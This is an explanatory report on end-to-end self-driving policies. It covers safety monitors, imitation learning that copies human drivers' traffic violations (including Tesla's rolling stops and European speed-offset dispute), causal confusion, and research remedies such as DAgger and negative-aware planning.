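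Safety margins are easier to calculate. At 5 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the taxi needs about 0.7 metres and 0.65 seconds to stop. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers about another metre in that time. Any spot that could hide a person should therefore be more than about 1.6 metres away. At 15 km/h, this distance would be 5.4 metres. In the 12 bad runs, the bus shelter was closer than 1.6 metres.

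What the engineers do next depends on what they have found:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The taxi mounts the kerb only for emergency vehicles, slowly and with a clear view of the pavement | Keep the behaviour |
| It responds to the wrong vehicles | Retrain the policy with more examples of them |
| It is dangerous only in conditions that the monitor can recognise | Restrict it in those conditions |
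| It could injure someone, and cars in service run the same software | Recall the software until a fix is ready |

In this case the engineers should both retrain the policy on breakdown trucks and make the monitor block any path over the kerb that passes within 1.6 metres of a possible hiding place. If the taxi's software is already in service, the developer should recall it first, because every car that runs it could make the same mistake beside a bus shelter. The engineers also need to find out why the monitor allowed the original path, since the same gap may let through behaviour unrelated to ambulances.

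Before releasing the new version, the developer can run it on fleet recordings in the shadow mode that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, which ranks the version's proposed paths by safety and comfort. The developer should also use the log to make lasting changes to its tests. *Safety is our business*, from the British self-driving software developer Oxa, describes turning lessons from investigations into new requirements, simulation scenarios and measures for monitoring cars in use.

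### What a monitor misses

The restriction on the taxi would work only if the monitor could detect an ambulance, a kerb and a place where someone might be hidden. Bagnell acknowledges that engineers can write a rule such as "don't depart the roadway" only if the system has a meaningful notion of a roadway. Engineers also have to think of the rule, and there was probably no rule about bus shelters until somebody read the taxi's log.

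A monitor that shares the policy's perception will share many of its errors. Suppose the policy fails to detect 1 in 100 pedestrians in some difficult kind of scene. If the monitor misses the same proportion independently, both will miss about 1 in 10,000. If the monitor uses some of the same sensors and networks, and misses half of the pedestrians that the policy misses, both will miss 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many, although the monitor may be no worse on its own. NVIDIA addresses this by running a second system with its own perception. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, and keeps a readable list of objects that engineers can test separately. Neither approach removes the problem entirely, because heavy rain or a parked lorry can affect every sensor at once.

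A stricter monitor catches more dangerous paths but also rejects more safe ones. Suppose that one proposed path in a million is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 99 per cent of the dangerous paths but also rejects 1 safe path in 10,000. It will then make about 100 needless interventions for each necessary one. If it checks ten paths a second, a million paths take about 28 hours of driving, so the car will brake or change course needlessly about every 17 minutes. A looser setting that rejects 1 safe path in 100,000 would reduce this to once in nearly three hours, but it might let through one dangerous path in ten. Improving the policy makes dangerous paths rarer, but the needless interventions continue, so a larger share of interventions are mistakes.

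Engineers can reduce the harm from these mistakes by matching how hard the car brakes to the strength of the evidence, or by letting the car choose the next-best path, as Aurora's trucks do. The monitor could also wait for three failed checks in a row before acting, which would filter out brief sensor errors. At ten checks a second, the two extra checks add 2 metres to the stopping distance of a car travelling at 10 m/s.

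Wayve objects to separate written limits altogether. Shirouzu reported that its vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict, whereas people stay safe by becoming more cautious. The ambulance case partly supports him, because a rule against ever leaving the road would have kept the taxi off the pavement but delayed the ambulance by 20 seconds, which could matter to the patient.

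Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Sequoia Capital that developers can't just add data "and hope that hallucinations go away", and that safety has to be part of the network's design. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its network but could find no details of how it works. *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (University of Warwick, 2025) describes a framework that Wayve and the university created for testing datasets against the conditions in which a car will operate. Such a test could reveal that a dataset contains too few ambulances at night, but it can't stop the car from taking a bad path once it is driving.

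Urmson expects developers who start with a pure end-to-end system to add limits eventually, one patch at a time, for instance to make a car stop fully at stop signs that people tend to roll through. He argues that it is better to plan for these limits from the start. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, likewise told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not "meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Axios also observed that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with Waymo's head start.

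The two companies' records aren't yet comparable because Waymo's service is driverless, while Wayve's London service with Uber, which opened on 3 September 2026, is supervised, according to Futurum Group's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads* (2026). Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. Even if that figure is right, it covers the whole system, including the sensors, the maps and the choice of where to operate, so it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

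A developer could measure that contribution by taking every moment in its logs when the monitor overruled the policy, replaying it in simulation with the monitor off, and counting how many runs end in a collision. Waymo, NVIDIA and Aurora give no such figures in their descriptions of these systems.

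## Whether copying human drivers also copies their law-breaking

Competent drivers break traffic law every day. They roll through stop signs on empty streets, keep pace with speeding traffic, and cross solid lines to get round stopped vans. Some of these habits are harmless or even helpful, but others are deadly. A policy trained by imitation learns from all of them, because the basic loss measures only how far the policy's output is from the human's, not whether that output is legal.

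### How a habit becomes the default

Suppose 95 of every 100 recorded drivers cross the line at a stop sign at 8 km/h, and the other five stop. If the loss is the squared difference in speed, a policy that outputs a single speed minimises it by choosing the average, 7.6 km/h (0.95 × 8). If the policy gives each action a probability and the car takes the most likely one, it crosses at 8 km/h. If the car instead samples actions according to those probabilities, it stops at one sign in 20. Recording more drivers of the same kind doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

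In real recordings, people presumably roll through a junction more often when it is clear, so a good policy may learn to roll then and stop when someone is crossing. That is better than rolling every time, but rolling is still illegal, and the policy has to detect the person in order to stop.

The most direct remedy is to remove every clip of a rolling stop, but in this example that discards 95 per cent of the data, and the drivers who remain may have had a particular reason to stop. If most of them were waiting for cross traffic, the policy may learn to stop for traffic and ignore the sign. Recording new driving avoids some of these problems. Tesla collects what it calls "golden manual" data in Europe by having trained operators drive by hand, and they had covered about 2 million miles by the time it filed for European approval.

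A developer can also keep the ordinary clips and give the rare correct ones more weight. Here, each clip of a full stop needs more than 19 times the weight of a clip of a rolling stop before stopping outweighs rolling. Anything else the full-stop clips have in common, such as unusually timid drivers, gets the same extra weight.

If training adds a penalty of λ times the square of the speed at the stop line, the policy's best speed there becomes 7.6 / (1 + λ) km/h. With λ = 1 the car crosses at 3.8 km/h, and with λ = 9 at about 0.8 km/h. Increasing this penalty slows the car but never quite makes it stop. A hard limit does make it stop if the software detects the sign, because separate code rejects any path that crosses the line before the car's speed has reached zero.

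### Rolling stops, first programmed and then learned

Tesla's best-known rolling stops were illegal, but they came from a rule that its engineers wrote, not from copying human drivers. From October 2020, test versions of Full Self-Driving could take a car through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), but only if the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and switched the feature off with a software update. It told the agency that it knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature.

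Tesla later replaced most of its hand-written planning code with a network trained on human driving. When its chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated the new system on a livestream in August 2023, he said Tesla had needed to look for clips of people stopping completely, because so few do. This part rests on Musk's account, whereas the recall is documented in NHTSA's public files. His account is plausible, though, and Chris Urmson of Aurora similarly expects that purely learned systems will need an added limit at stop signs.

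A learned habit is harder for a regulator to remove than a programmed feature. In 2022, NHTSA could identify a rolling-stop feature with a list of conditions, and Tesla could turn it off. When a policy has learned rolling stops, there is no separate feature to turn off, so the developer has to retrain the policy or add a limit, then test whether the car now stops.

Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities suggest that its cars still had difficulty with stop signs in 2025. A test counted as failed if the safety driver took over, either for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. The cars passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests (92.9 per cent), the second-lowest rate of 24 categories. The lowest was for keeping out of bus lanes. Human drivers often break both rules, so the policy may have copied them. But Tesla doesn't report what went wrong in the failed tests, and some may have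 involved a hidden sign or a worn road marking.

### Tesla's speeding exemption in Europe

Tesla's European software had two functions that could take a car over the speed limit, according to an assessment of the system by Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency. Contextual speed adapts the car to surrounding traffic if the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. The speed offset lets the driver choose a margin, originally up to 50 per cent above the detected limit, and the car may use some or all of it depending on the situation. The offset is a programmed setting, so the case is only partly about copying. But Tesla argues for exceeding limits on the grounds that a car should sometimes do what the drivers around it are doing, and the same argument arises with imitation.

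Tesla asked for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, to drive at "the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic conditions". Its evidence was a study of 708 randomly selected moments from its European test fleet. In each, the contextual function had raised the car's maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was ahead or behind, going the same way. Tesla excluded moments when the car or the typical surrounding vehicle was below 25 km/h, leaving 680. In 668 of these, the Tesla was at or below the median speed of the traffic around it. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle.

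The study shows that when the test cars exceeded the limit, a nearby vehicle was usually speeding too. It can't show how often the cars speed, because Tesla selected only moments when the car was already speeding. It also doesn't cover empty roads, since every sample had another vehicle nearby. If that vehicle was following the Tesla, it may have been matching the Tesla's speed. The study also uses the speed of traffic as its standard, so a car doing 65 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit passes if everyone else is doing 65.

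The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of tests. The approval applied only in the Netherlands, although other countries could recognise it. RDW stressed that the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control. Its general manager of type approvals, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters that "if it is good enough for the Netherlands, it is good enough for Europe", as CNA reported.

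After a parliamentary discussion in June, RDW gave more detail in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It described more than 1,000 test runs of its own, over 3,000 hours of testing, and checks on how Tesla had collected and analysed its data. RDW had also increased Tesla's mandatory reporting from yearly to monthly. In April, RDW had called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver so strictly, but in the later explanation it used the phrase "at least as safe". Neither statement mentions speed limits, which became the main objection elsewhere.

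The Swedish Transport Administration warned in a letter of 30 April, obtained by Reuters, that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation (Claims Journal, 2026). It recommended that Sweden and other member states vote against EU-wide approval of Tesla's system unless the company removed the feature. Officials in Denmark and Estonia, which had allowed the system, said that the driver is responsible, although the Estonian official still considered speeding a concern.

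In September 2026, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, called on the European Commission and member states to reject both speed functions in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*. A Belgian road-safety group had just reported that Tesla's system frequently exceeded speed limits and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is prohibited, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The group found speeding on 55 per cent of the 30 km/h stretches it tested, according to Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*.

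According to the headline of the Claims Journal story, the group attributed much of the speeding to misread limits, which is a different fault from imitating fast drivers. A car may speed because its driver set an offset, because the policy is keeping up with traffic, or because the software has the wrong limit. Removing the offset fixes only the first problem. Better training data might fix the second, but a car that mistakes a 30 km/h limit for a 50 km/h one will speed even if every driver in its training clips obeyed the law.

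Tesla gave Traficom two reasons for keeping the offset. The driver needs some room to correct the car when it has detected too low a limit, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic that doesn't. Traficom replied that the same margin "enables intentional speeding". Since speeding is very common in Finland, it expected that people might often speed with the system too. The software prevented this only on motorways, where it held the car to the Finnish maximum of 120 km/h.

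On 6 October, Germany's transport minister announced a deal with Tesla to limit the margin to 10 per cent in Germany and promised to support rapid approval across the EU. On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved the change. *De +50 % à +10 %* (Tesla Mag, 2026), from a French magazine for Tesla owners, quotes RDW as saying that the margin exists for cases where safety and traffic flow require it. The margin now returns to zero every time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default, though RDW did not specify which. RDW called these changes minor and said the system still works in the same way. *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that RDW approved further restrictions later that month, including a requirement to keep hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

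The reduction matters most on slow streets. Suppose a child steps out, and the car takes one second to start braking and then slows at 8 m/s². From 30 km/h, it stops in 12.7 metres. From 33 km/h, the most the new margin allows in a 30 km/h zone, it is still doing 19 km/h after 12.7 metres. From 45 km/h, which the old margin allowed, it has only just begun to brake at that distance and is still doing almost 45 km/h. The new margin removes most, but not all, of the extra danger. It is a percentage of the limit the car has detected, so if the software mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h one, the car may do 55 km/h.

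By early November, ten countries including the Netherlands allowed the system. For EU-wide approval, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population, must vote in favour. Sweden still wants no margin, and France objects to speeding in towns, according to Lautier. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. The Danish road authority told Reuters that if member states reject the application, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it.

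### Red lights and NHTSA's investigation

In the United States, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million cars. It began with 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and focused mainly on cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. By December 2025 the agency had counted at least 80 reports. The investigation was still open in April 2026. That month, ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked whether RDW had known about it and what Tesla had done to prevent the same problems in Europe. RDW had already said that the American and European versions are not comparable.

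The reports don't give a rate of running red lights, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many red lights the cars stopped at. Imitation also explains this behaviour less well than it explains rolling stops, because nearly all drivers wait at a red light, and a policy that copied the most common behaviour would wait too. Drivers who hurry through as the light changes could have taught the policy to enter late, but a car that stops and then sets off while the light is still red has probably responded to something else, such as a green light for another lane.

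Tesla reports that its cars failed 846 of 34,024 traffic-light tests in Europe, or about one in 40. By Tesla's account, none of the failures was critical to safety, and the routes were deliberately difficult. However, the safety driver took over in every failed test, so the results don't show much about what would have happened with nobody at the wheel. At this failure rate, an ordinary driver who met 20 equally difficult lights a day would have to intervene about once every two days.

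### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo has been trying to correct the opposite fault, excessive caution. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had deliberately made its robotaxis more assertive, and that passengers and other drivers had noticed them changing lanes more forcefully and setting off more quickly. Waymo said it made the change because very passive cars disrupt busy traffic.

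Driving can be both assertive and legal. For example, a car that sets off promptly on its turn at a four-way stop obeys the law and shows other drivers what it is going to do. But a developer that trains a policy to hesitate less can easily encourage illegal driving too, since a reward for making progress also rewards driving through an amber light. Developers that make their cars more assertive should therefore count traffic violations as well as crashes before and after the change.

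In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. The Danish and Estonian officials' argument that the driver answers for any violation therefore does not apply to a driverless car. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. One U-turn is not enough to tell whether Waymo's cars had begun to break the law more often, and nothing connects it to the change in driving style.

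### When breaking a rule is good driving

Some apparent law-breaking is legal. Under rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code, drivers must not cross a solid white line on their own side of the centre, but if the road is clear they may do so to pass a stationary vehicle, or a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. A car in Britain may therefore cross the line to get round a stopped delivery van when the road is clear. A car programmed never to cross it would be stricter than the law and would block the street.

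Where the law has no exception, it helps to consider how much delay obeying would cause and who would bear the risk of disobeying. A car behind a stopped van may wait half an hour if it refuses to pass, and it can check that the oncoming lane is clear before pulling out. Stopping fully at a stop sign takes only a couple of seconds longer than rolling through. Tesla's 2022 feature allowed a roll only when the software had detected nobody nearby, which removes the protection of a full stop when it is most useful. A full stop also protects people the software has missed, because it gives the sensors another second or two to find them and gives pedestrians time to see the car.

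Matching the speed of traffic is harder to judge. A car that joins a motorway much more slowly than the traffic creates a hazard, so Tesla's argument has some force there. It is much weaker on a residential street, where the people at risk are mostly outside cars and gain nothing from smoother traffic. The number of cars matters too. If 100 cars average 60 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit, and ten of them slow to 50 instead of matching the traffic, the average falls to 59, and further if the cars behind have to slow down as well. Each human driver decides how much to speed in one car, but a developer decides for every car that runs its software, which by June 2026 included nearly 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands alone.

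This is a reason not to leave such decisions to developers, or to the drivers they happen to have recorded. Leaving them to the supervising driver works only for choices the driver makes knowingly. A driver who sets an offset of 10 per cent has chosen to speed, but one whose car speeds up because of surrounding traffic or a misread sign has to notice and correct it. The law holds both drivers equally responsible.

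The remaining candidates are the authorities that write the rules. According to Traficom, if the European Commission authorises Tesla's exemption, it must then adapt the general legislation, which will take around two years, and after that every manufacturer can use the same technology. Any margin negotiated for Tesla could therefore become the standard for all of them. The committee that will vote meets in private. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects to an unelected committee making the decision this way, and RDW declines to comment on the discussions because they are confidential. Britain's rule about the white line, by contrast, lists the vehicles a driver may pass and the speed below which the exception applies, so an engineer can program it, an inspector can test it, and an oncoming driver can know about it in advance.

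## Whether the policy has learned the right cues

A policy can stop at every red light in its training clips without responding to the light. In many of those clips, the car ahead has stopped, the cross traffic is moving, and the recorded car is already slow. Each of these cues predicts that the human driver will keep braking, so a policy that relies on one of them may match the recordings almost as well as one that relies on the light. The two policies behave differently only when the other cues don't match the light, for example when the car arrives first at a red light on an empty road.

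Researchers call it causal confusion when a policy relies on something that accompanied the driver's action in the recordings but did not cause it. If nobody knows which cues a policy uses, its good record on familiar roads is weak evidence of how well it will drive on unfamiliar ones.

### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration of a policy learning the wrong cue. Two networks of the same design learn from the same recordings of a human driver. Model A receives the view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both match the recordings closely. On the road, model B brakes for pedestrians, but model A has learned to brake when the light is on. Since the light comes on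 only after the car brakes, it is off when model A approaches a pedestrian, and the model doesn't brake.

The light is an easy cue to learn because it always looks the same and is in the same place, whereas pedestrians vary. It also correctly indicates nearly every recorded moment of braking except the first.

Causal inference has a notation for this error. Suppose the driver brakes 10 per cent of the time. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 100 per cent. But if somebody switched the light on by hand, the driver would carry on as before, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 10 per cent, the same as if somebody had switched it off. A policy needs the second kind of probability, because once it controls the car, its own actions determine when the light comes on. Recordings alone generally can't provide that probability, however many there are, so someone has to intervene and observe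 what changes.

The two cars are hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in video games by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. In Pong, policies given the previous action predicted the player's actions in held-out recordings better than policies without it, but they played the game worse.

They also cite an earlier experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's own recent path predicted the recorded actions better than one that didn't, but its distance score was about half as high (145 against 269) and it had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision figures vary a lot, so that ratio is rough. Still, as with ChauffeurNet, the worse driver would have scored better in open-loop testing.

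### A stopped car that stays stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, used a more realistic simulator and found a similar fault, which they called the inertia problem. Suppose a recorded car waits 30 seconds at a red light, and the recorder saves ten frames a second. The car is stationary and stays stationary in 299 of the 300 frames, and starts to move in the last. A policy that has learned "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is right 99.7 per cent of the time, but once the car has stopped for any reason, it may never set off again.

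The researchers recorded 100 hours of driving by a program with access to the exact position of everything in a simulated town with 2.9 km of road. Their policies learned to turn one camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction into steering, throttle and brake commands. They then tested the policies in this town and in a second one, in familiar and new weather, with three levels of traffic. Each task had 25 trips, and a trip failed if the car had a significant collision or ran out of time.

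In the second town, with new weather and no traffic, a policy trained on 10 hours of recordings completed 91 per cent of its trips and ran out of time on 4 per cent. A policy trained on all 100 hours completed only 55 per cent and ran out of time on 42 per cent. Some of those cars may have run out of time for reasons other than getting stuck, so Codevilla and colleagues also counted the trips in which the car had stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least the last eight seconds. That share also rose as they added data. The extra 90 hours came from the same short stretch of road, so they added more waiting but little new driving.

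The results at traffic lights suggest that the policies had learned other cues specific to the first town. Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 hours reduced the share of lights that the car crossed on red from 47 to 27 per cent in that town, but raised it from 64 to 78 per cent in the second town with new weather. The policies also reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the recordings, although neither should affect whether a car brakes.

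### How small errors build up

Even a policy that has learned the right cues makes small errors, which can carry the car into positions absent from the recordings of human driving, as happened in ChauffeurNet's early tests. The policy is more likely to make a mistake in these positions, which may take the car even further from what was recorded.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in situations that the human driver met, and T the number of steps in the journey. If each mistake costs at most 1, the policy's expected cost exceeds the human's by no more than

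T²ε

The limit grows with the square of T, the number of steps, because the policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can lead to others at up to T later steps. With an error rate of 0.01 and a journey of 100 steps, the limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which allows for a mistake at every step. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 1.

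The true figure usually lies between these extremes. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own last prediction, so one error makes the following predictions wrong until another error happens to cancel it. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

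With ε = 0.01, this gives about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps, 1.9 in 20 steps and 29 in 100. Doubling the length of a short journey nearly quadruples the mistakes. Unlike a sequence predictor, a driver who drifts slightly can steer back, so these numbers don't predict how often a real car goes wrong. But they explain why a policy that is 99 per cent accurate on recordings may be unable to finish a trip.

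### Remedies for drift and for false cues

The most direct remedy for drift is to show the policy how to recover. ChauffeurNet did this by adding artificial disturbances to its training data. Codevilla and colleagues instead disturbed the car during recording, nudging the steering for half a second to two seconds at a time, and trained the policy only on the corrections that followed.

Engineers have to guess which disturbances matter. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), which finds them by letting the policy drive. Engineers first train a policy on an expert's driving, then let it drive and record the situations it gets into. They ask the expert what the right action would have been in each, add the answers to the original data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

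If a policy makes mistakes at rate ε in the situations it actually reaches, its total penalty over a journey of T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert drives from then on. If an expert would need five steps to correct a mistake, each with a penalty of 1, then a 100-step journey at an error rate of 0.01 adds at most 5 × 100 × 0.01 = 5. But if a mistake puts the car in front of a lorry, no expert can correct it, so u can be as large as the rest of the journey and the bound can again grow with the square of the journey's length.

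DAgger can also correct a false cue. When model A drives towards a pedestrian while the dashboard light is off, the expert says to brake, which gives the next policy an example of braking without the light. Artificial disturbances don't help here, because moving the car half a metre sideways leaves the light on.

The drawback is that an expert has to be available to answer, and someone has to let an unfinished policy make mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe a variant that consults the expert only when a second network estimates that the policy's actions differ greatly from the expert's. On real roads, developers already train policies on corrections by supervising drivers, which serve a similar purpose but cover only the mistakes that a driver notices in time.

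Other remedies make the false cue harder to use. ChauffeurNet's developers removed the car's past motion from half of the training examples. Many later policies use a single camera image so that they can't just continue what the car was doing, but one image shows little about how other road users are moving. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to also estimate the car's speed from the image, which pushed it to learn visual signs of speed such as open road or a green light. In the second town with new weather and no traffic, this raised the share of completed trips from 66 to 90 per cent, though some cars still got stuck.

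*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes a more general method. It trains one network to drive with any subset of its inputs. It then finds the right subset by letting the network drive with different subsets, or by asking an expert about situations where those subsets lead to different actions. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs, over a million for 20 inputs, so the method needs a shortcut to search them. Camera images add another difficulty because they aren't already divided into separate causes.

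*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses one false cue, the previous action, by training a network to discard information about it. According to Chen and colleagues, this method worked on simple simulated robots but did not scale to complex driving from camera images.

### What has changed since 2019

These experiments are now dated. Codevilla and colleagues had 100 hours of driving from one small town, whereas Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours from real roads. A dataset that large contains many more moments when one cue appears without another, such as a lone car waiting at a red light. Developers also train and test their policies in closed loop far more than they used to, and some use reinforcement learning, which doesn't reward a car for sitting still. A commercial robotaxi that regularly failed to move at green lights would be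 unlikely to pass testing.

The cause of the problem remains wherever developers still train policies by imitation. In the 2024 revision of their survey, Chen and colleagues noted that researchers had tested remedies for causal confusion in settings modified to make it easier to study, but had not yet shown that the remedies improved the best driving systems. New remedies keep appearing, such as *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people looked to steer the network's attention towards what mattered to them. Current research policies still receive the kind of input that caused trouble in the older experiments. One from late 2026, described below, takes a single camera image and the car's last four positions.

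### Two policies in unfamiliar roadworks

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tests how two publicly available end-to-end policies cope outside familiar conditions. LEAD uses cameras, lidar and radar, while SimLingo uses only cameras and builds on a language model. Both do well on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. *Safe2Drive* runs them without retraining on 100 new scenarios: 75 work zones with lane changes, merges and detours, 10 scenarios with pedestrians in or beside the road, and 15 with someone hidden behind a vehicle or a building.

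LEAD's driving score fell from 94.70 on Bench2Drive to 39.95 in tests by Sahu and colleagues, and SimLingo's fell from 85.07 to 41.00. LEAD had a collision in 43 per cent of its runs and SimLingo in 45 per cent. The researchers' own safety score was lower still, at 11.85 for LEAD and 15.27 for SimLingo, mostly because it is multiplied by a measure of how smoothly the car drove. Without this factor, the scores are about 37 and 38.

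A large fall in the driving score does not by itself show that the policies had learned the wrong cues. Sahu and colleagues chose scenarios with hazards, and any driver would probably do worse on them than on a general test. The score also multiplies penalties. If each of two infractions halves the score, a completed route scores 25 instead of 100, so a few more ordinary mistakes per route can cause a large drop.

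One crash shows how much the difficulty of a scenario matters. On a stormy night, a child ran across the road and was visible to SimLingo's camera for 0.65 seconds before the car hit them at 35.9 km/h. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and wet-road braking of 6 m/s², even a perfect response could have slowed the car by only about 8 km/h. If SimLingo made a mistake, it was driving that fast in a storm.

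LEAD had 1.2 seconds, enough to slow by about 19 km/h under the same assumptions, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. This poor driving could result from an uncertain, intermittent detection just as easily as from a wrong cue.

The failures in work zones are more suggestive of a wrongly learned cue. Sahu and colleagues report that the policies struggled even in towns from their training data, so unfamiliar streets can't fully explain the failures. A policy that has learned to follow painted lines will drive well on ordinary roads and badly where barrels direct traffic across the lines. This would be the same kind of causal confusion as in the dashboard light example, because the lines and the correct path coincide almost everywhere else. But a policy might also fail because it doesn't recognise barrels, or because it can't steer the car through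 a narrow gap.

A control experiment could separate these explanations. Engineers could leave the barrels in place and repaint the lines to match them. If the policy then succeeded, it had been following the painted lines. If it still failed, they could remove the barrels and keep the traffic to test whether the traffic was the problem. Sahu and colleagues report no such runs, and no results for a human or a rule-based planner on the same scenarios.

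They also point out that all three of LEAD's scenarios with red-light violations took place on clear days, as did four of SimLingo's six. They interpret this as a weakness in deciding when a visible signal requires a stop, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If three violations were spread at random across three kinds of weather, all three would happen in the same kind one time in nine.

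### Training on unsafe alternatives

Plain imitation gives the policy examples of what to do but none of what to avoid. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, add unsafe paths to the training of a policy that predicts both future camera images and its own path. For each recorded scene, they search a library of about 16,000 paths for ones that average 0.3 to 1 metre from the human driver's path but fail a safety check, for instance because they lead to a collision or leave the road. They found at least one such path for 86 per cent of their training examples.

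Training then penalises the policy for coming too close to an unsafe path:

penalty = max(0, 0.9a − d)

Here a is the distance from the unsafe path to the human's path, and d is the distance from the unsafe path to the policy's. Suppose the human passes the delivery van safely and a path 0.8 metres closer would clip its mirror, so a is 0.8. If the policy's path is 0.5 metres from the unsafe path, the penalty is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. If the policy copies the human exactly, d is 0.8 and the penalty is zero. A second part of the training teaches the network to rank the human's path above the unsafe ones in that scene.

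Extra training with unsafe paths raised the policy's score on a set of difficult scenes from 37.7 to 40.4, while the same amount of extra training without them raised it only to 38.2. Zhang and colleagues report trying out settings on the test scenes, which probably inflates the result, but the other settings scored at least 39.0. In a separate closed-loop simulator, the gain came entirely from easy scenarios, where the score rose from 64.0 to 81.7, while scores fell slightly at each of the three harder levels.

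The method can teach a policy that half a metre of clearance matters beside a parked van, which imitation may not do if nearly all the recorded drivers left enough room. But it compares different paths through the same scene, so it doesn't correct false cues in general. Breaking the link between a cue and an action requires training scenes in which the cue changes but the right action stays the same. Zhang and colleagues describe a related method, TakeAD, that builds its comparisons from moments when an expert took over, so it may include some scenes where a false cue caused the car to make a mistake.

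### Caution or confusion

A car that stops for no obvious reason may have detected a hazard that people missed, or it may be responding to something irrelevant. The puzzling manoeuvre in Dolgov's account looked wise in hindsight because there was a pedestrian behind the bus, and would otherwise have looked like a fault. Training can also produce timid driving by chance. When Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in their random starting point, one hit other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop even when nothing threatened it, which would look like more careful driving in a single clip.

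Engineers can tell the two apart by replaying the scene with one thing changed, as with the taxi that mounted the kerb. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reproduces an example in which removing a pedestrian from an image changes the policy's output from "Stop" to "Go". This is good evidence that the pedestrian was a reason for stopping.

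Suppose a car has stopped behind a delivery van even though the oncoming lane is clear, and the log shows someone partly hidden beside the van. Engineers could try the following changes.

| Change to the replay | Expected result if the car is being cautious | Result that would suggest confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the person | It passes the van | It still waits |
| Keep the person, but change the van's colour and the shadows | It still waits | It passes the van |
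| Remove the person, and start the replay with the car moving slowly | It passes the van | It passes only if it starts in motion |
| Add a similar person to a scene where the car normally passes | It slows or waits | It passes as usual |

The third change tests for inertia. If the car waits when it starts from rest but passes when it starts at 5 km/h, its own speed was probably the cue.

A single replay can't show whether the policy has learned the right cues. If an oncoming cyclist would also have made the car wait, the car will still wait after the person is removed, even though the policy had responded to both. Adding the person to an otherwise empty scene avoids this problem. Editing can also introduce new cues, such as a smudge where the person used to be, so engineers should make the same kind of edit in a part of the scene that shouldn't affect the car and check that its behaviour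 stays the same. They also need to test many scenes, since a policy may use the right cue by day and a different one at night.

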